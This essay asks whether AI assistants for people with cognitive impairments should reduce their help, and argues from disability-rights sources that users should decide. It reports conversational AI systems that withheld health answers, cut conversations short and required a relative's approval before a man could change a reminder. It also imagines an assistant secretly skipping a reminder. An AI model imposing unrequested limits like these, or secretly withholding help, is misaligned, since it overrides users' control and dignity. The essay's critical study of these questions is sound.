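A withdrawal test can show whether a man can plan his food shop alone, but not whether he should have to. Support should usually stay if his ability is declining or practice isn't improving it. It can also stay because he would rather spend the effort on something else. Only he can judge that, so he should decide, with help if he needs it, whether his assistant fades.

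### The case against fading by default

Fading works only if the person can take over the task. Someone with Alzheimer's disease is unlikely to do so, and an assistant that kept reducing its help would mostly record failures. Other people have stable impairments that don't respond to practice. R.P., for example, still needed her pager after using it for about five years.

Fading also takes time and energy, even when it works. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) cites research in which wheelchair users sometimes preferred a carer to do a task because using a device took more effort than it was worth.

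Planning can involve the same trade-off. If the man's weekly shop takes him 45 minutes longer to plan alone, that adds up to 39 hours a year. He may also be too tired afterwards to cook what he has bought. Whether planning alone is worthwhile depends on what else he would do with the time, which a therapist can't tell from his scores.

### Independence as control

Disabled activists have long argued that people can be independent and still rely on help. The independent living movement, which grew from the middle of the twentieth century, defined independence as control over one's own life. In *What is Independent Living*, Ratzka (2003) wrote that its members wanted the choices and control that other people take for granted, and did not "want to do everything by [themselves]".

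The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has adopted a similar definition. In *General comment No. 5 (2017)*, it warns against interpreting independent living solely as the ability to do daily activities alone. It describes personal assistance as human help that the disabled person directs, choosing who helps, when and how. People who find directing their assistants hard can get support with that too. By analogy, the woman with the blood pressure tablets could rely on an AI assistant every day and still be independent, provided she controls what it does.

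*Rethinking Interdependence in HCI* (Yildiz and Gerling, 2026) cites research in which professionals tended to define independence by self-care tasks, while disabled people defined it as being in control and making decisions. A developer who counts only the steps a user completes unaided is using the professionals' definition.

In *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design*, Bennett, Brady and Branham (2018) proposed interdependence as one possible approach that complements independence. They emphasised that people often create access together, and that disabled people contribute more to this than others notice. The woman's brother drives her to the surgery, for example, and she may look after his children in return. An assistant that treated the lift as a failure to manage alone would misunderstand how the two of them live.

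According to Yildiz and Gerling, some disabled critics fear that the idea hides the difference between the mutual reliance everyone experiences and the dependence that others impose on disabled people. Care relationships can also be very unequal. The woman's relationship with a software company is even more unequal, because she may need the assistant every day while the company could easily do without her business.

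Jang and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on technology and disabled people's social lives. They suggest that designers ask "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?" They use "dependence" to mean that someone else sets the terms, whether the person is alone with a device or has people helping. By that definition, a man whose therapist takes away his assistant against his wishes is dependent even when he plans his shopping by himself.

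### The case for fading

Another reason to fade help is to give the person more control. Someone who can't manage without a product has to accept whatever its maker does with it. The company may raise the price, change how the assistant behaves or close the service, as happened to NeuroPage.

*Depending on Independence*, a researcher's account of using assistive technology every day, gives examples of both kinds of loss. Smart thermostats failed in winter, which could have been dangerous. A mechanism for moving from wheelchair to bed gradually eroded a physical skill the researcher had worked hard to gain, but early speech recognition software unexpectedly retrained the researcher's handwriting. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that people may not notice how an aid is affecting a skill until they need the skill again.

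A company that charges a monthly subscription earns more when users stay dependent, so it has little commercial reason to make fading work. Insurers and public services can have the opposite incentive, because they save money when support ends, and they might describe a cut as fading. Both incentives are reasons to keep the decision with the user.

The man with the weekly shop could keep the assistant and still prepare for losing it. Planning one shop a month alone would take him an extra nine hours a year, compared with 39 if he planned every shop alone. Nobody has tested whether monthly practice is enough to keep such a skill, but he could tell from his results whether it was slipping. He would also need to check that his wife hadn't taken over the planning on those days.

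### What users say about protective AI

Too much protection can also take control away from people. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment used conversational AI for things like health questions, memory training and company. They interviewed 31 participants directly, including all 22 with mild impairment. For the other 14, including all 11 with severe impairment, they relied on doctors and relatives.

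To protect users, some systems avoided definite answers to health questions or cut long conversations short, while others issued warnings or required a relative's approval. When a 60-year-old man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, the system required a second person's face before allowing the change. Another man objected to being told to consult his family about things he could decide himself, saying, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity."

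Some systems also asked questions instead of giving answers, to keep users thinking. The questions helped one man who had lost his medicine remember, step by step, where it was. But the man with the reminder said that the questions continued when he was already tired and made him want to stop using the system. A fading assistant that holds back its answers could also make people want to stop using it.

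Caregivers valued the limits, and Meng and colleagues conclude that these limits support people with severe impairment. That is plausible, because some of these people could no longer compare options or follow several steps. But the researchers did not measure whether the limits prevented harm, and they had no direct accounts from the people with severe impairment.

Nearly all the users with mild impairment described conflicts between safety and control, but such conflicts were almost absent from accounts of severe impairment. They may have persisted but been harder to see. People with severe impairment used the systems less often and for simpler things, and caregivers made many of the choices. One caregiver said, "She just does whatever she's told." Some users with severe impairment may have been unable to recognise or express an objection.

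People's wishes can also change. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry, but was now "just right for me". The study compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show how often wishes change this way. It does suggest that an assistant should ask people what they want while they can still object, and shouldn't treat later silence as agreement.

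### The dignity of risk

Any reduction in help risks mistakes. Perske (1972) argued in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* that protecting people from every risk harms their dignity and development. (The title uses a term now considered offensive.) He called for disabled people to have a "fair and prudent share" of ordinary risk, suited to what they could do.

Perske, who ran a disability association in Omaha, had visited services in Denmark and Sweden. In Stockholm, youth clubs required members with intellectual disabilities to learn the way from home to a clubroom in the city centre. The clubs also took members to unfamiliar districts and expected them to get home alone, by asking strangers and finding the right bus. At a Swedish workshop, deaf workers operated heavy lathes. They couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, so the foreman taught them to watch for it.

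These are a visitor's observations, and Perske doesn't say how many people got lost or hurt. Some of the methods would also be hard to defend now. Club leaders sometimes arranged to be "called away" on outings so that members had to entertain themselves. An assistant that secretly skipped a reminder to see what happened would be doing something similar. In both cases, people can't choose whether to take the risk because it is hidden from them.

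Some people also prefer to avoid risk. For *I'm Not a Risk-Taker*, Behrens, Anderson and colleagues (2022) interviewed seven nursing home residents with dementia, who described themselves as risk avoiders. Seven people can't represent everyone with dementia, but their answers are a reason not to pressure people into doing tasks unaided in the name of dignity.

Staff can find it hard to let people take the risks they want to take. Murray, Gillis and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Dignity of Risk Education*, collected more than 600 surveys from health staff in Nova Scotia. Most knew little about the dignity of risk but thought it important to apply. They said paternalism, fear of liability and an excessive focus on safety made this difficult. A software company that fears a lawsuit over a missed dose may likewise require a relative's approval for everything.

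People can negotiate a risk instead of forbidding or ignoring it. *Community-engaged intervention mapping for developing the DIGNITY program* distinguishes safeguards, which people agree on beforehand, from repair, which limits the harm afterwards. If the man wants to plan an outing alone, he could carry a charged phone and taxi money as safeguards. If he still gets lost, the assistant could guide him home.

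### Support with making decisions

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities covers who may make decisions. In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets the article by distinguishing mental capacity from legal capacity. Mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions, which varies between people and situations. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties and to act on them. The committee holds that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away someone's legal capacity.

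In supported decision-making, the person decides with whatever help they choose, such as a trusted friend or information in plain language, while in substitute decision-making someone else decides. The committee originally counted a system as substitute decision-making only if it had three features, but a later correction to *General comment No. 1* replaced "and" with "or". A system now counts if it removes legal capacity, if someone other than the person can appoint the decision-maker, or if decisions rest on what others consider the person's best interests.

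When nobody can find out what a person wants, even after serious efforts, the committee requires the "best interpretation of will and preferences". If the woman could no longer say whether she wanted to stay on her tablets, her brother would have to go by what her past words and choices suggest, rather than by what he thought best for her.

The committee also says that one aim of support is to build people's skills so that they can make decisions with less support later, "if they so wish". It wants governments to train people to judge when they need less, and says people must be able to refuse, change or end support at any time.

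These duties fall on governments and concern legal decisions, so they don't directly regulate an app that plans errands. Many countries still have guardianship laws, and in 2025 the committee told North Korea to abolish its own (International Disability Alliance, 2025). Lawyers still disagree about hard cases, such as when a person's wishes are unclear or following them would be very dangerous. But the principles are a workable basis for agreeing to less help from an assistant.

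### Agreeing to less help, and getting it back

No trial has tested the arrangements proposed below. The woman with the tablets sets the goal. She may want to plan her own errands, or only to stop missing appointments so that she can think about other things. A therapist can tell her what seems achievable, and her brother can tell her what he has noticed, but neither chooses for her.

Poor insight makes this harder, because she may believe she already plans everything herself. A general question such as "Would you like less help?" would then mean little to her. The assistant could ask about a particular errand instead: "Last time, I put the steps in order. Would you like to try that part yourself next time?" It could then ask her to explain in her own words what will change and how to get the help back. If she can't, the assistant should explain again more simply before changing anything.

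Her agreement should cover one kind of task for a few weeks, and then the assistant should ask again. If she disagrees with its account of who did what, she could plan a harmless errand alone and compare the result with her prediction. She may still disagree afterwards. If she doesn't want to try this, the help stays as it is.

She may also refuse help she needs. If she turns off prompts for the shopping list, the assistant should accept that, because she has the right to take risks such as forgetting the rice. She also has the right to turn off the reminder for her tablets, but if she does, the assistant should explain what could happen, offer a different kind of reminder and ask whether she wants to talk to someone she trusts.

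She could prepare for such moments by writing down what she wants the assistant to do if she later refuses reminders. The UN committee supports planning ahead and says the person should decide when the instructions start and stop applying. But her earlier instructions may conflict with what she wants on the day, and her right to change support at any time is a reason to follow her present wishes. She and the people she trusts should discuss this conflict in advance, while she can explain which wish should count.

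Getting help back should be easier than giving it up. She should be able to restore it with one request in ordinary words, without giving a reason or getting anyone's approval. If she asks for full plans more often than she meant to, as the chess players did with their tip button, the assistant can raise that later, but it shouldn't refuse her at the time. She might also fail to ask, because asking is itself something she has to start. So the assistant should offer more help after she misses several steps, following the fall-back rules she has agreed to.

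She should also decide what caregivers see. The UN committee requires supporters to respect people's privacy, and monitoring can change what people are willing to reveal. One man in the study by Meng and colleagues didn't "dare to say everything" when a system told him it was recording him. If the woman hides a missed tablet because her brother might find out, the assistant won't have the information it needs to help her.

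The safest starting point is to share nothing until she chooses a person and a purpose. Her brother might get a message if she misses an urgent appointment, but not her conversations or daily scores. She should be able to see what he receives and stop it. Even a record of her progress could harm her, because a relative could use her mistakes to argue that she can't run her own affairs, or an insurer could use her successes to cut her support.

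### Three people compared

These three people are invented. The table separates the parts of planning that each might take over from the parts where help should remain.

| Person | Help that could fade | Help that should stay | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man four months after a head injury | Naming and ordering the steps of familiar weekly tasks | Reminders for medicine, and checks on expensive or dangerous plans, until he has recovered further | He does, with a therapist and a friend he has chosen |
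| A woman of 38 with ADHD | Breaking projects into steps, if she wants to learn this | Prompts to start, and deadline reminders, for as long as she finds them useful | She does |
| A woman with early dementia | Any prompt that comes before she has had time to act | Help with starting, ordering steps and staying safe, which will probably have to increase | She does now, and she chooses who will support her decisions later |

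The man has the strongest reason to try fading, because he may still be recovering and many people with brain injuries can learn a planning routine. He should review the plan often, since his abilities may change within weeks. He may have poor insight, so the friend can point out problems he doesn't notice. If his unaided planning stops improving after a fair trial, he can keep the help without having failed.

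The woman with ADHD has no earlier level of ability to recover. She may learn to divide up a project but still need a prompt to begin each morning. Nobody has shown that such prompts can be faded successfully in adults with ADHD, and she may see no more reason to give them up than to give up her calendar. Her employer may be the main threat to her control, because a work assistant that tracks her open windows and idle time could also show them to her manager. She should be able to use it without sharing those records.

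For the woman with dementia, long-term fading is the wrong aim, but the assistant can still avoid doing more than she needs today. Waiting briefly before each prompt, as the COACH handwashing system did, could let her keep doing what she can. Even as she needs more help with the steps, she can still choose what she eats and whom she visits. Behrens and colleagues note that people with dementia can express values and preferences long after their decision-making is affected.

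Early on, she should record which risks she accepts, which routines matter to her and what each relative may know. Her supporters will later need that record to work out what she wants, but they should also watch how she responds. If she starts switching off the speaker whenever it prompts her at breakfast, they should treat that as an objection and look for another way to help, even if she once agreed to the prompts.
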